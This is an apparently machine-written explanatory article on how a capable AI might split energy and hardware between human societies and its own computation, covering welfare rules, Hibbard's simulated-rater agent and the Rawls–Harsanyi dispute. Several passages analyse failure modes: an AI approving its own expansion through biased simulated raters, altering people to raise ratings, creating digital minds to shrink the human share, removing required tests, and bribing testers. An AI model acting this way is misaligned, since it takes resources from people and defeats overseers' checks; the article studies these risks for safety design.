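# How an AI should divide resources between human societies and its own computation

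## The question, the allocation rules and one worked division

How an AI should divide resources between people and its own computation is a question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on human values. Suppose a very capable AI controls a stock of energy, raw materials and hardware, and tries to serve people. It can leave part of the stock for human societies to use as they choose (the human share) and use the rest for its own computation (the computation share). The problem is how large each share should be and what rule should set it. Most of the tools for answering this come from welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks ways of distributing benefits.

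An AI with that much control is hypothetical, but computing already competes for energy with other uses. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The IEA projects that this could reach roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that planned data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds what the grids can currently support.

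### Three meanings of "computing human values"

An AI could "compute human values" by working out what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the system infers a goal from examples of human behaviour instead of having its designers specify one in advance. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes versions that learn from a single expert and versions that look for people's motives in large datasets. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that works from utility values that individual people assign. Resources used this way are value-learning computation, and the natural point to stop is when further inference would no longer change what the AI does for anyone. Even with more hardware, somebody has to decide whose behaviour counts as evidence, and people's existing choices may be mistaken, so Gabriel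 concludes that inference from human data cannot solve the alignment problem by itself. Similarly, an AI can learn what people think about the rule for dividing resources, but someone still has to decide what to do with their answers.

Value-realising computation is meant to be good in itself: the AI runs minds that have good lives. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats this as a danger, because a utilitarian AI, one that tries to produce as much well-being as possible, might aim to replace all biological life with digital life. Here it is much harder to see where the demand for hardware would stop, because if running one happy mind is good, running another is presumably good too.

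Investment in computing means building hardware now so that people can have more later. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy (about 3,600 terawatt-hours) by 2035, or about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if barriers to wider uptake come down. If an AI diverted electricity from households because of that estimate, it would be investing on their behalf. Whether that was right would depend on the size of the return, how long people had to wait for it, and who received it.

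An argument for one kind of computation does not necessarily support the others. People would want an AI to understand them properly, which is a reason to devote some resources to value learning but not to fill a continent with data centres running happy minds.

### Four rules

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a set of numbers that represent how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general allocation problem in a form that covers every rule below:

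$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} \; W\big(U_1(x_1),\dots,U_n(x_n)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of the resource that party $i$ receives, and the amounts can't add up to more than the supply. The function $U_i$ converts that amount into the party's utility, $u_i$. The social welfare function $W$ scores the resulting list of utilities.

$U_i$ describes how much good each additional unit does a party. If each extra unit does less good than the one before, the function is concave, meaning that its graph rises but flattens out. $W$ expresses an ethical choice about how to weigh one party's utility against another's.

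The **weighted utilitarian rule** picks the division with the largest weighted sum:

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) use each group's size as its weight. They point out that researchers in decision theory, philosophy and AI have mostly worked with this rule, often without reflecting on it. Gabriel suggests that AI in particular might come to favour it because many AI systems learn by maximising a total reward over time, and a moral theory with the same structure is probably easier to build into them than one based on rights. The rule has two well-known weaknesses. A small group with very intense preferences can dominate the sum, which philosophers call fanaticism. The sum also requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one agent's gain is larger than another's, and these are hard to justify.

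The **Rawlsian rule**, or maximin, picks the division in which the worst-off party does best:

$$W = \min_i u_i$$

The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what their place in society would be. In Chen and Hooker's reconstruction of his argument (*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, 2020), nobody could rationally accept a policy that made her the least advantaged unless she would have been even worse off under any other policy. The economist John Harsanyi started from the same veil but concluded that people would choose to maximise average well-being, which leads back to the utilitarian sum.

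Rawls applied his principle only to the basic institutions of a society and to primary goods, the things that any rational person would want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Chen and Hooker acknowledge this restriction but argue that the principle can plausibly be extended to distribution in general. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of mathematical methods for decision-making, states maximin as a rule about the welfare of the worst-off individual or social class without arguing for the extension. Maximin over utilities is therefore an economists' adaptation, and anyone who wants an AI to follow it needs an argument beyond Rawls's authority.

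A **concave rule** adds up the utilities after a transformation that gives gains to the badly off more weight. The family that researchers discuss most is α-fairness:

$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \geq 0,\ \alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i$$

At α = 0 this is the plain sum, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin. In between, α determines how large a loss to a richer party a gain to a poorer one can offset. If one party has utility 8 and another has utility 2, a small gain to the poorer party offsets a loss to the richer one that is four times as large at α = 1 and sixteen times as large at α = 2. Chen and Hooker object that α has no meaning outside the formula, so it is not obvious what value suits a given problem. They prefer a threshold in the same units as utility, with priority for any party whose utility is within that threshold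 of the lowest.

The **Nash rule**, after the mathematician John Nash, picks the division with the largest product of gains:

$$W = \prod_i (u_i - u_i^0)$$

where $u_i^0$ is what party $i$ would get if the parties reached no agreement. When every $u_i^0$ is zero, the rule coincides with α = 1, since the division that maximises a product also maximises the sum of its logarithms. Nash derived the two-person version from a set of axioms, and later economists showed that certain rational bargaining procedures lead to the same result. Chen and Hooker are not persuaded that this makes the outcome fair, because an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair agreement even if the bargaining itself is perfectly rational.

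### One hundred units

Dividing 100 units of a resource such as energy shows how much these rules differ. People get $x$ units and have utility $\sqrt{x}$, because the first units keep them fed and warm and later ones matter less. Computation gets the rest, with utility $(100-x)/10$. This function is linear, so the last unit does as much good as the first, as it might if each unit ran one more equally happy mind. Both utilities range from 0 to 10. The functions are invented, and the answers below illustrate the rules rather than recommend a split.

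Start with the weighted sum, with weight $w$ on people and $1-w$ on computation:

$$w\sqrt{x} + (1-w)\,\frac{100-x}{10}$$

Moving one more unit to people adds about $w/(2\sqrt{x})$ to the weighted sum and subtracts $(1-w)/10$. The sum is largest where these are equal, at $\sqrt{x} = 5w/(1-w)$, or at $x = 100$ if that formula gives more than 100 units. Under maximin, the best division is where the two utilities are equal, at $\sqrt{x} = (100-x)/10$, because people's utility rises with $x$ and computation's falls. Under the Nash rule, with zero as the no-agreement point for both sides, the best division maximizes the product $\sqrt{x}\,(100-x)/10$, which peaks where $100 - x = 2x$.

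| Rule | Human share | People's utility | Computation's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 1/3 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Weighted sum, w = 1/2 | 25 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Concave, α = 1/2 | 31.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Nash (same as α = 1) | 33.3 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Concave, α = 2 | 35.3 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Maximin | 38.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Weighted sum, w = 2/3 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 |

The weighted rule is very sensitive to the weight. Moving $w$ from one third to two thirds raises the human share from 6.25 units to the entire stock, and the rule gives no basis for choosing the weight. The other rules give people between 31 and 38 units, but those results also depend on assumptions. If we apply maximin to the units themselves, which is closer to Rawls's concern with goods, each side gets 50 units. The Nash result depends on what happens without an agreement. If computation would keep 50 units anyway and people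 would get nothing, the human share drops to 16.7. If people would keep 25 units and computation would get nothing, it rises to 58.9. Doubling all of computation's utility values would change the weighted and maximin answers, but not the Nash one.

The rules' allocations differ much more as the stock grows. If the AI has 10,000 units to divide and the two functions stay the same, the weighted sum with equal weights still gives people exactly 25 units, or 0.25% of the total, because every unit beyond that does more good as computation. The Nash rule still gives people a third, or 3,333 units. Maximin gives them about 9,050, because they need that many to match the utility of a party whose utility rises linearly. Choosing maximin over equal weights now multiplies the human share by more than 350, whereas with 100 units the choice could reasonably have seemed a matter of taste.

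Fixing a floor in advance could avoid some of this, for instance by requiring that people get at least 40 of the original 100 units regardless of the sum. This is easy mathematically, because the floor is just another constraint, and it raises people's share under equal weights from 25 units to 40. Building an AI that reliably respects the floor may be harder. Gabriel notes that respect for rights may be difficult to guarantee in agents that learn and decide by following an optimisation function.

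### Claimant or means

The example gives computation a utility function without explaining why it should have one. In Chen and Hooker's framework, the parties to a division are the stakeholders, the individuals or groups who are affected by the decision and receive the utility. Their running example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages, where the stakeholders might include the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the wider community. The computer that processes the applications is not on that list, and few people would add it.

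Value-realising computation is different if, as intended, it runs minds that have experiences. Such minds can do well or badly, so the utility function belongs to them. They are the claimants, and the data centre has no claim of its own, just as a house has none. All four rules then apply between people and digital minds, as does the problem of comparing their utilities.

If weights follow group size, as in the formula that Moore and colleagues use, an AI can shrink the human share by creating more digital minds. With the same utility functions as before and as many digital minds as people, $w$ is one half and people get 25 units. If the AI runs twice as many minds as there are people, $w$ falls to one third and people get 6.25 units.

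Rawls's veil of ignorance also leaves open who the parties are. Someone has to decide that before the argument can show how they should treat each other. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* observes that people who imagine themselves behind the veil rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, and that AIs could leave humans out of the contract in much the same way.

Value learning and investment give computation no claim of this kind. They are means to human ends, so the term $(100-x)/10$ should disappear from the calculation. The remaining question is how much computing serves people best. Suppose each unit of computing returns $r$ units to people later, and people value present and later resources as $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{r(100-x)}$. The best amount to leave them now is $100/(1+r)$, which is 50 units if computing merely returns what went in and 25 if it returns three times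 as much. The return from value learning is different, because the computing is worthwhile only if it improves what the AI does with everything else. The four rules still apply, but among people, for instance between a town that gives up electricity today and the people who benefit in twenty years.

People have now received 25 units in two cases, one where digital minds are equal claimants and one where computing is a good investment. In the second case, the AI should give resources back to people if the investment returns less than its builders hoped, but a disappointing return would not weaken the claim of minds that already exist. If the hardware runs no minds and returns nothing to people, nobody benefits from the other 75 units, and all four rules give people the full 100.

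## Hibbard's agent, which simulates people to learn what they value

An AI that treats computing purely as a means to human ends still has to decide how much computing people would want. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a design for an AI that could decide this. The AI predicts the results of each action it could take, asks simulated versions of real people to rate those results, and takes the action with the best combined rating. Acquiring more hardware is one of those actions, and the hardware has no utility of its own, so the design doesn't recommend a particular share of resources for humans. The AI should take a resource from people only if their combined rating of the result is higher than their rating of the result of leaving it alone.

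### Learning first, acting later

Hibbard's design has to get around a circular problem, since an AI is safe to release only once it knows what people value, but it takes a powerful AI to learn that. He doubts that people could simply write down their values. In experiments he describes, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Many readily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard expects statistical learning to do better, as it has in machine translation, where programs that learn from large samples of text outperform programs built on linguists' rules.

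He splits the work between two agents. A watching agent, $\pi_{model}$, observes the world and reports a model of it, but does nothing else. It looks for the program $q$ that best explains what it has observed:

$$\lambda(h_m) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h_m \mid q)\,\varphi(q)$$

Here $h_m$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $m$, $P(h_m \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce that history, and $\varphi(q)$ is larger for shorter programs.

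An agent that never acts can't find out how people respond to an AI, so many surrogate agents talk to people for it. Each surrogate deals with one person and has no contact with the other surrogates, so none can build a model of society that it could use to manipulate people. Hibbard proves that the observing agent cannot gain by misreporting its model, because its score depends only on events that have already happened. The proof rules out deliberate distortion, but the model could still be wrong about people, and every later step relies on it.

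### Why present people do the rating

A second agent, $\pi_{act}$, uses the finished model to choose actions. In the simplest version of the design, it evaluates a possible future by finding a simulated person there and asking her, in ordinary language, to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1. She might give different answers in different runs of the model, so the agent averages them by probability:

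$$u_d(z')\big(h_d(z')\big) = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')}$$

The person is $d$, the future is $z'$, and $h_d(z')$ is her experience of it. Each $z''$ is one way the conversation could go, and $w(z'')$ is the rating she gives in that conversation. Parents or guardians answer for young children. Nobody has to understand how the model produces these answers. This is an advantage because Hibbard thinks people couldn't identify values by examining the model's inner workings.

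The trouble is that she lives in the future that the AI is choosing. It could raise her rating by making her life better, but it could also operate on her brain so that she is content with anything. Hibbard therefore has people rate the future as they are now. The agent runs two copies of the model, one stopped in the present and one at the future date, and links them so that the present-day simulated person can look around the future world and listen to it before she answers. The formula changes in one place:

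$$u_d(z')\big(h_d(z')\big) \;\longrightarrow\; u_d(z_m)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

The experience $h_d(z')$ is still in the future, but the values $u_d(z_m)$ are those she holds at time $m$, when the agent is deciding. The agent therefore no longer gains by altering her later. If she would be appalled to see her future self made content by surgery, that future gets a low rating.

Hibbard acknowledges that people learn less about a life by looking at it than by living it, but he expects people as a group to recognise a catastrophe. Smaller losses are harder to judge. A person touring a future with less electricity might notice the dark streets but underestimate how hard a tenth winter of rationing would be. She also answers from her present knowledge and prejudices, rather than from what she would want on reflection.

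Only people who exist at the time of the decision get to rate, so the AI can't improve its score by creating new people who are easier to please. This also stops it from shrinking the human share by running more digital minds, which an AI that weights groups by size could do. Hibbard suggests that the raters decide by consensus who else counts as human, and he wants this to cover beings "created by novel means" who deserve a say. A digital mind could therefore become a claimant, but only if the existing raters admitted it. The AI also relearns everyone's values at regular intervals, because we wouldn't want our world run on the prejudices of past centuries.

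The AI uses the simulated raters only to make predictions. If they were detailed enough to have experiences, the AI would already be running minds with interests of their own, and it would need a reason for not counting those interests.

### Average, minimum or a compromise

For each future, the agent now has one rating per person, $u_d$, and has to combine these ratings. Hibbard considers the plain average, the minimum (maximin applied to ratings) and a concave rule, which applies a function $f$ to each rating and then averages the results.

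Suppose there are only two people. In future A, the AI builds data centres on the second person's farmland and uses them to find a treatment for the first person's illness. In future B, it builds nothing. In future C, it takes part of the land and finds a less effective treatment. The ratings below are invented, and $f$ is the square root.

| Future | First person | Second person | Average | Minimum | Average of square roots |
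|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.600** | 0.2 | 0.724 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | **0.5** | 0.707 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.4 | **0.749** |

The AI would choose A under the average, B under the minimum and C under the square-root rule. Each person's values are the same under all three, so the AI could learn those values perfectly and still not know whether to take all of the land, part of it or none.

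Hibbard prefers the concave function, which he compares to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare, but he doesn't say how concave it should be. The degree of concavity also affects which option the rule picks. The square root corresponds to α = 1/2 in the α-fairness family. The rule would pick A with α below about 0.2 and B with α above about 3.

Hibbard objects to the minimum partly on political grounds. Even the most progressive societies help people other than the very worst off, so he doubts that the public would accept an AI that helped only the worst off. There are also two technical problems. One arises when nothing can satisfy a particular person. If a third person rates every future 0, the minimum is 0 for A, B and C alike, so it can't be used to choose between them. The averages fall to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.38, but A still comes first, because someone who gives every future the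 same rating doesn't affect how an average ranks them.

The other problem is unavoidable death. Hibbard's agent gives a dead person a rating of 0, so if someone will die whatever the AI does, nothing it does for anyone else can raise the minimum rating above 0. The designers could leave that person out of the minimum, or score the death higher than the last rating the person gave while alive, but then the AI might be able to raise the minimum by causing the death.

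Harsanyi (1975) points out in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that Rawls favoured a version of maximin with a tie-break. If the worst-off person does equally well under two arrangements, you compare the second worst off, then the third, and so on. This would deal with both of Hibbard's technical problems. With the dissatisfied third person included, the second-lowest ratings are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the rule picks B again. But Hibbard's agent has to multiply the value of each future by its probability, so that value must be a single number, which a series of tie-breaks doesn't provide.

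### Harsanyi against Rawls

Harsanyi's more basic complaint was that maximin is an irrational way to make decisions. In his example, you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin you must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much you prefer the Chicago job. You could also never cross a street, because a car might hit you.

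Harsanyi's own argument for average utility is that people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of being any member of society, $1/n$ in a society of $n$. Maximising expected utility then means maximising the average. Applied to Hibbard's ratings, this argument supports taking the plain average, which favours future A. Hibbard's raters know who they are, and some will rate selfishly, but averaging gives everyone's rating the same weight, as Harsanyi's equal chances do.

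Rawls objected to using probabilities that have no evidence to support them. Harsanyi replied that maximin doesn't avoid them. Someone who decides based only on the worst position acts as if she were certain, or nearly certain, to end up in it, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already drawn a distinction that weakens this objection. He described maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty as "two very different things", and said that his reasons for the standard were independent of the rule. If that's right, the Chicago job example doesn't count against the standard, because accepting the standard doesn't require people to plan their careers by maximin.

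Harsanyi's examples about distribution still apply, though. In one, a society can spend a surplus either on advanced teaching for an exceptionally gifted and eager mathematician or on training for someone with a severe intellectual disability, who would gain very little from it. With invented ratings, the teaching might raise the mathematician from 0.6 to 0.9, and the training might raise the other person from 0.30 to 0.31. The minimum rule selects the training, even if a thousand mathematicians would have to go without teaching. The average and the square-root rule both select the teaching.

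Maximin therefore doesn't reliably protect the human share. If another data centre would make the worst-off person slightly happier, the AI has to build it even if everyone else ends up worse off. If it would make him slightly less happy, the AI can't build it, however much others would gain.

Another of Harsanyi's examples works less well against Hibbard's version of the rule. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only one dose of antibiotic. With it, one patient would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi says that maximin gives the dose to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate. But if the patient who goes without it dies, Hibbard's agent scores the minimum as 0 in both cases, and the tie-break would favour the patient who can recover. The choice depends largely on whether "worst off" refers to people's situation before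 the decision or after it.

Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. He thought a society violates this principle if it puts one person's interests second because someone else would benefit more. Harsanyi found this forced. He argued that denying someone a resource to which he had no prior right isn't the same as using him, and that if it were, giving absolute priority to his trivial need would use everyone else. This reply is strongest when the AI is distributing something that nobody owns yet. The Kantian complaint is harder to dismiss in future A, where the AI takes land that a person already farms, although Harsanyi thought it was a stretch to apply the principle even to using someone's property without permission.

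According to Gray's lecture slides *Harsanyi and Rawls*, one of Rawls's more practical reasons for his rule is that it needs less information about utility. To find the minimum, you have to know who is worst off, but not whether one person's gain is twice as large as another's loss. This is an advantage if the AI's measurements are rough, but the AI must still compare people and judge whether one person's 0.2 is really worse than another's 0.4.

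Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither man made a technical mistake. Rawls's setup models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi's models impersonality, so whether to allow probabilities is a question of political philosophy. If Moehler is right, the designers can't expect an AI to settle the choice between the average and the minimum by getting better at decision theory. Hibbard's compromise at least avoids the worst of Harsanyi's examples, since it doesn't let a tiny gain to one badly off person override everything else.

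### Estimating what extra computing is worth

An AI that maximises almost anything has a reason to acquire hardware. Hibbard gives the example of a chess program that dismantles the world to enlarge its chess brain. Modelling human values gives an AI another reason, because no computer that could exist in this universe would solve his equations exactly, so it could always gain accuracy. He wants the agent to expand only when doing so raises the expected ratings, so it has to estimate how much an expansion would raise them. It can't do this by calculating what it would decide with the extra hardware, because it doesn't have that hardware yet and its current hardware would be too slow to keep up with events.

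Chapter 8 of the book replaces $\pi_{act}$ with a self-modelling agent, which learns from its own record. After each action, the agent keeps track of how well things went, as judged by the simulated people. Leaving out some technical details, the score at time $t$ for an action taken at time $i$ is:

$$pv_t(i,l,k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}} \sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_l, h_k, h_j)$$

The term $u(h_l, h_k, h_j)$ is the combined rating that people as they were at time $k$ give to the course of events up to time $j$, according to the model that the agent had learned by time $l$. The discount $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later ratings count slightly less. The fraction in front makes recent actions, which have only a few ratings so far, comparable with older ones.

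Hibbard sets both $l$ and $k$ to $i-1$, the moment just before the action. Each action is then judged by the people of its own time, so the agent learns to keep up as values change. But this also gives it a reason to change people itself, because raters who are easier to please would give its later actions higher scores. To remove that reason, he adds a check on whether an action has changed the raters:

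$$\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}} \sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,\big[\,u(h_{i-1}, h_n, h_j) - u(h_{i-1}, h_{i-1}, h_j)\,\big]$$

If $\delta$ is positive, people at the later time $n$ like the same events better than people did before the action, and the action may have altered their values. The strictest of his three versions of the test fails an action if $\delta$ is positive at any later time. The others use the average difference or its trend. An action that fails scores 0. This policy is cautious and could penalise harmless projects, such as a power station that the neighbours opposed and later came to like.

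The agent now has a list of its past actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and their scores, $ov_t(1), ov_t(2), \dots$, which together make up the record $h'_t$. It learns a model of this record in the same way that it learned a model of the world, and uses it to predict the score $r$ of each possible next action $a$:

$$v(h_t a) = \sum_{r} \rho\big(ov_t(t+1) = r \mid h'_t a\big)\; r$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected score. Hibbard compares this to chess programs. Their playing strength rises so regularly with the number of moves they look ahead that researchers can predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

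The agent can learn from upgrades only if the record contains some. Hibbard therefore adds a trial period in which the designers force both upgrades and damage on the agent, so that it can learn how each affects the scores. The agent chooses for itself only after this period.

Suppose the trials give the agent 10, 20, 30 and 40 of 100 units of energy, and the scores are 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.66. Each increase up to 30 units improves services enough to make up for the energy people lose, but the increase to 40 doesn't. The agent would therefore take 30 units and leave people 70. Nobody has to add a separate penalty for the energy it takes, because people rate their lives as a whole and their scores already reflect the loss.

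This works only if the program contains no standing instruction to expand. Hibbard warns that one could lead the agent to take resources from people whether or not they would be better off. A built-in drive for self-protection would be similarly dangerous because the agent might disable people as a precaution.

### Could the agent approve its own expansion?

The scores in the record come from simulated people, and the simulation runs on the same computing whose budget the agent is setting. Suppose the model underestimates how much people mind losing energy, and the simulated raters give the four trials 0.60, 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76 when real people would have given 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.66. The agent will then take at least 40 units. When it later checks the outcome, the same kind of simulated rater will score it as good.

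Real people can complain, and the agent learns its next model from a history that includes their complaints. That should improve the scores it gives to later actions. But because $l$ is fixed at $i-1$, the agent always scores an expansion using the model it had before the expansion. The simulated rater may see the protests in the resulting world, but how much they bother her still depends on the old model.

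The check on $\delta$ can detect that an AI has changed people, but not that it has misunderstood them, because it compares earlier and later versions of people within a single model. If the model underestimates their attachment to something by the same amount in both versions, the difference is zero and the expansion passes.

The agent can expand needlessly even if its model's errors don't favour expansion. Suppose ten expansion plans are each exactly as good as the status quo, and the model is equally likely to rate each one 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. If the errors are independent and the model rates the status quo correctly, the chance that it rates at least one plan above the status quo is 1,023 in 1,024. The agent picks the option with the highest rating, so it will almost certainly expand for no benefit.

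The model's ratings are also least reliable when the case for more computing looks strongest, because a poor model leaves the agent with the most to learn. An inaccurate model could instead lead the agent to reject an expansion that people would have welcomed. The agent can reconsider that decision the next year, but farmland is difficult to give back once a data centre has been built on it.

The obvious remedy is to ask real people before any large expansion. Hibbard uses simulated raters because his agent considers far too many possible futures for real people to judge each one. That is a good reason to simulate people for everyday choices, but a weak one for deciding whether to double the computation share, since that decision would come up rarely enough to put to a vote.

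### Hibbard's safeguards

Hibbard thinks it is probably impossible to prove that any agent with limited hardware in the physical world is safe, and he doesn't claim to have a proof for his own. He would rather estimate the probability of failure and reduce it. He thinks the designers should keep the agent from acting until the estimated errors in its model and its ratings fall below a preset threshold. This would help with the budget problem as long as the designers can estimate the errors without relying on the model, for example by comparing its predicted ratings with what real people say.

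Most of the other precautions in chapter 8 concern the agent's hardware and program. The program includes functions for testing whether new hardware will run its algorithms correctly. Hibbard lets the agent use these functions but doesn't require it to, because if a required test lowered its expected score, the agent would have a motive to remove the test. The agent also has no action that directly rewrites its program, although he concedes that no simple filter would catch indirect methods, such as building another machine to do it. A new data centre could pass all the hardware tests and still run a mistaken model of what people want.

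Chapter 9 describes a test that does involve real people. A proposed agent acts in a simulated world until a set end date, and people then explore the results on a screen, much as they would use Google Earth. They have to wait until the simulation ends because the agent might otherwise try to bribe them. If they found data centres where the farms used to be, they could object even if the simulated farmers had given that future the highest rating. The test could therefore expose an AI that has misread people's values, but it's less likely to expose one that has mispredicted the consequences, because the testers see only what the model predicts. Hibbard wants the results made public, partly because testers with access to a very powerful AI would be tempted to use it for themselves.

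He regards politics as a greater danger than technical failure, and chapter 10 shows how easily an owner could change whom the agent serves. The owner only has to replace equal weights with a weight $c(d)$ for each person:

$$\sum_{d} c(d)\, u_d, \qquad \sum_{d} c(d) = 1$$

Each person's weight might match their ownership share in the AI. If the farmer in the two-person example owned 90% of the AI, the weighted ratings for A, B and C would be 0.28, 0.50 and 0.435, and the AI would leave his land alone. If the first person owned 90%, the ratings would be 0.92, 0.50 and 0.715, and the farmer would lose his land. Hibbard argues that the law should treat the designers and managers of advanced AI as representatives of all humanity, and that the public should have access to their work.

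The design also requires surveillance of nearly everyone, which Hibbard admits is extremely intrusive. He considers letting people opt out. The AI could still observe someone who refused to talk to a surrogate agent and count her ratings, perhaps less accurately. If she opted out of the model entirely, her only protection would be other people's compassion. The AI could take the energy she uses without affecting its score unless somebody else minded.

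Hibbard suggests that where several AIs serve different owners, each AI might also model the people it doesn't serve, and designers could prohibit any action that lowers one of those people's ratings too far. This limit would help protect a minimum share for each person, though he expects it to be difficult to enforce on competing systems. Because the limit would depend on modelled ratings, an AI that underestimated how much people minded losing their land could violate it without detecting the violation.

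## Three ways of putting different agents' utilities on one scale

Hibbard's agent can average people's ratings because everyone uses the same scale from 0 to 1, and the agent treats one person's 0.4 as equal to another's. People and digital minds may have no shared scale, in which case someone has to decide how much of one party's utility is worth one unit of the other's. Depending on that decision, when an AI divides 100 units of energy, the human share can range from a quarter of a unit to more than 90 units.

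### Utility has no natural zero or unit

Economists usually build a utility function from an agent's choices between gambles, with a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose people think that 25 units of energy for certain are exactly as good as a coin toss between all 100 units and none. The utility of 25 units must then lie halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100 units. The numbers 0, 5 and 10 fit this preference, but so do −40, 30 and 100, and nothing that people choose could show that one set is right and the other wrong. In general, if $u$ represents an agent's preferences, so does

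$$a\,u + b \qquad (a > 0)$$

The constant $b$ moves the zero and $a$ changes the unit, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. You can compare two thermometers by putting them in the same boiling water, but no such test exists for two agents' utilities. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's.

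### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Harsanyi had an argument for adding up utilities that doesn't use the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum from conditions on individual and social preferences. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a modern version of this aggregation theorem for two or more parties, who rank lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It has four assumptions:

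- Each party's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Apart from consistency in the ranking, the important one is independence, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* puts in plain words: adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which of them is better.
- The social ranking, which here would be the AI's own, satisfies the same axioms.
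- If every party finds lottery $p$ at least as good as $q$, so does the AI, and if some party also strictly prefers $p$, the AI strictly prefers it too (Strong Pareto).
- For each party, there are two lotteries between which that party alone is not indifferent (Independent Prospects).

The 100-unit example meets the last condition. People are indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss for the whole stock, but computation does better if people get the 25. Computation is indifferent between an even split and the coin toss, but people prefer the split. Given all four assumptions, the AI's utility function has to be

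$$v_0(p) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(p) + c, \qquad w_i > 0$$

One could resist this conclusion by rejecting independence for the social ranking. Under maximin, giving everything to people and giving everything to computation are equally bad, because one party ends up with zero either way. Independence implies that a coin toss between them is just as bad. But the toss gives both parties an expected utility of 5, and many people would think it fairer than giving the whole stock to either side.

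Accepting every assumption doesn't determine how to divide the energy, because any positive weights satisfy the assumptions, including weights that leave people 6.25 units and weights that leave them all 100. The weights $w_i$ are unique only after someone has chosen a utility function for each party, since multiplying $v_i$ by 10 and dividing $w_i$ by 10 doesn't change the AI's ranking. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) lists this among the main objections to the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, and credits it to the economist Amartya Sen. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism but concede that they don't show that the weights are equal. Nebel's *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) treats the weights as constants with units of their own. On that reading the theorem needs no interpersonal comparisons, but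 an AI would still need a way to determine the constants.

Sen had a deeper objection, which John Weymark later formalised. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function describes how people choose between gambles, and it may not measure how well off they are. People's utility in the example is $\sqrt{x}$, but suppose this curve flattens only because they dislike risk, and their well-being rises in proportion to the energy they get, as $x/10$. Both functions rank riskless outcomes in the same order. But the sum of well-being is now $x/10 + (100-x)/10$, which equals 10 for every division, so the utilitarian rule ranks all divisions equally.

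### What each rule has to compare

How utilities must be compared depends on the rule for dividing resources. As Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a utilitarian has to compare different agents' gains and losses, so their utilities must be in the same units but don't need the same zero point. If you add 5 to one agent's utility in every division, each total rises by 5 and the best division stays the same.

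Maximin requires comparing the two parties' utility levels. Adding 5 to people's utility makes them look better off, so their share falls from 38.2 units to 13.4. Squaring both parties' utilities doesn't change who is worse off, so maximin still gives people 38.2 units, but the sum of utilities is now largest when one side gets everything.

The Nash rule needs neither comparison. Multiplying one party's utility by 10 multiplies the product of gains by 10 for every division, so the same division still has the largest product. Adding a constant to a party's utility raises its utility with and without an agreement by the same amount, so its gain doesn't change. But the rule does need a no-agreement point, which is the utility each party would have without an agreement.

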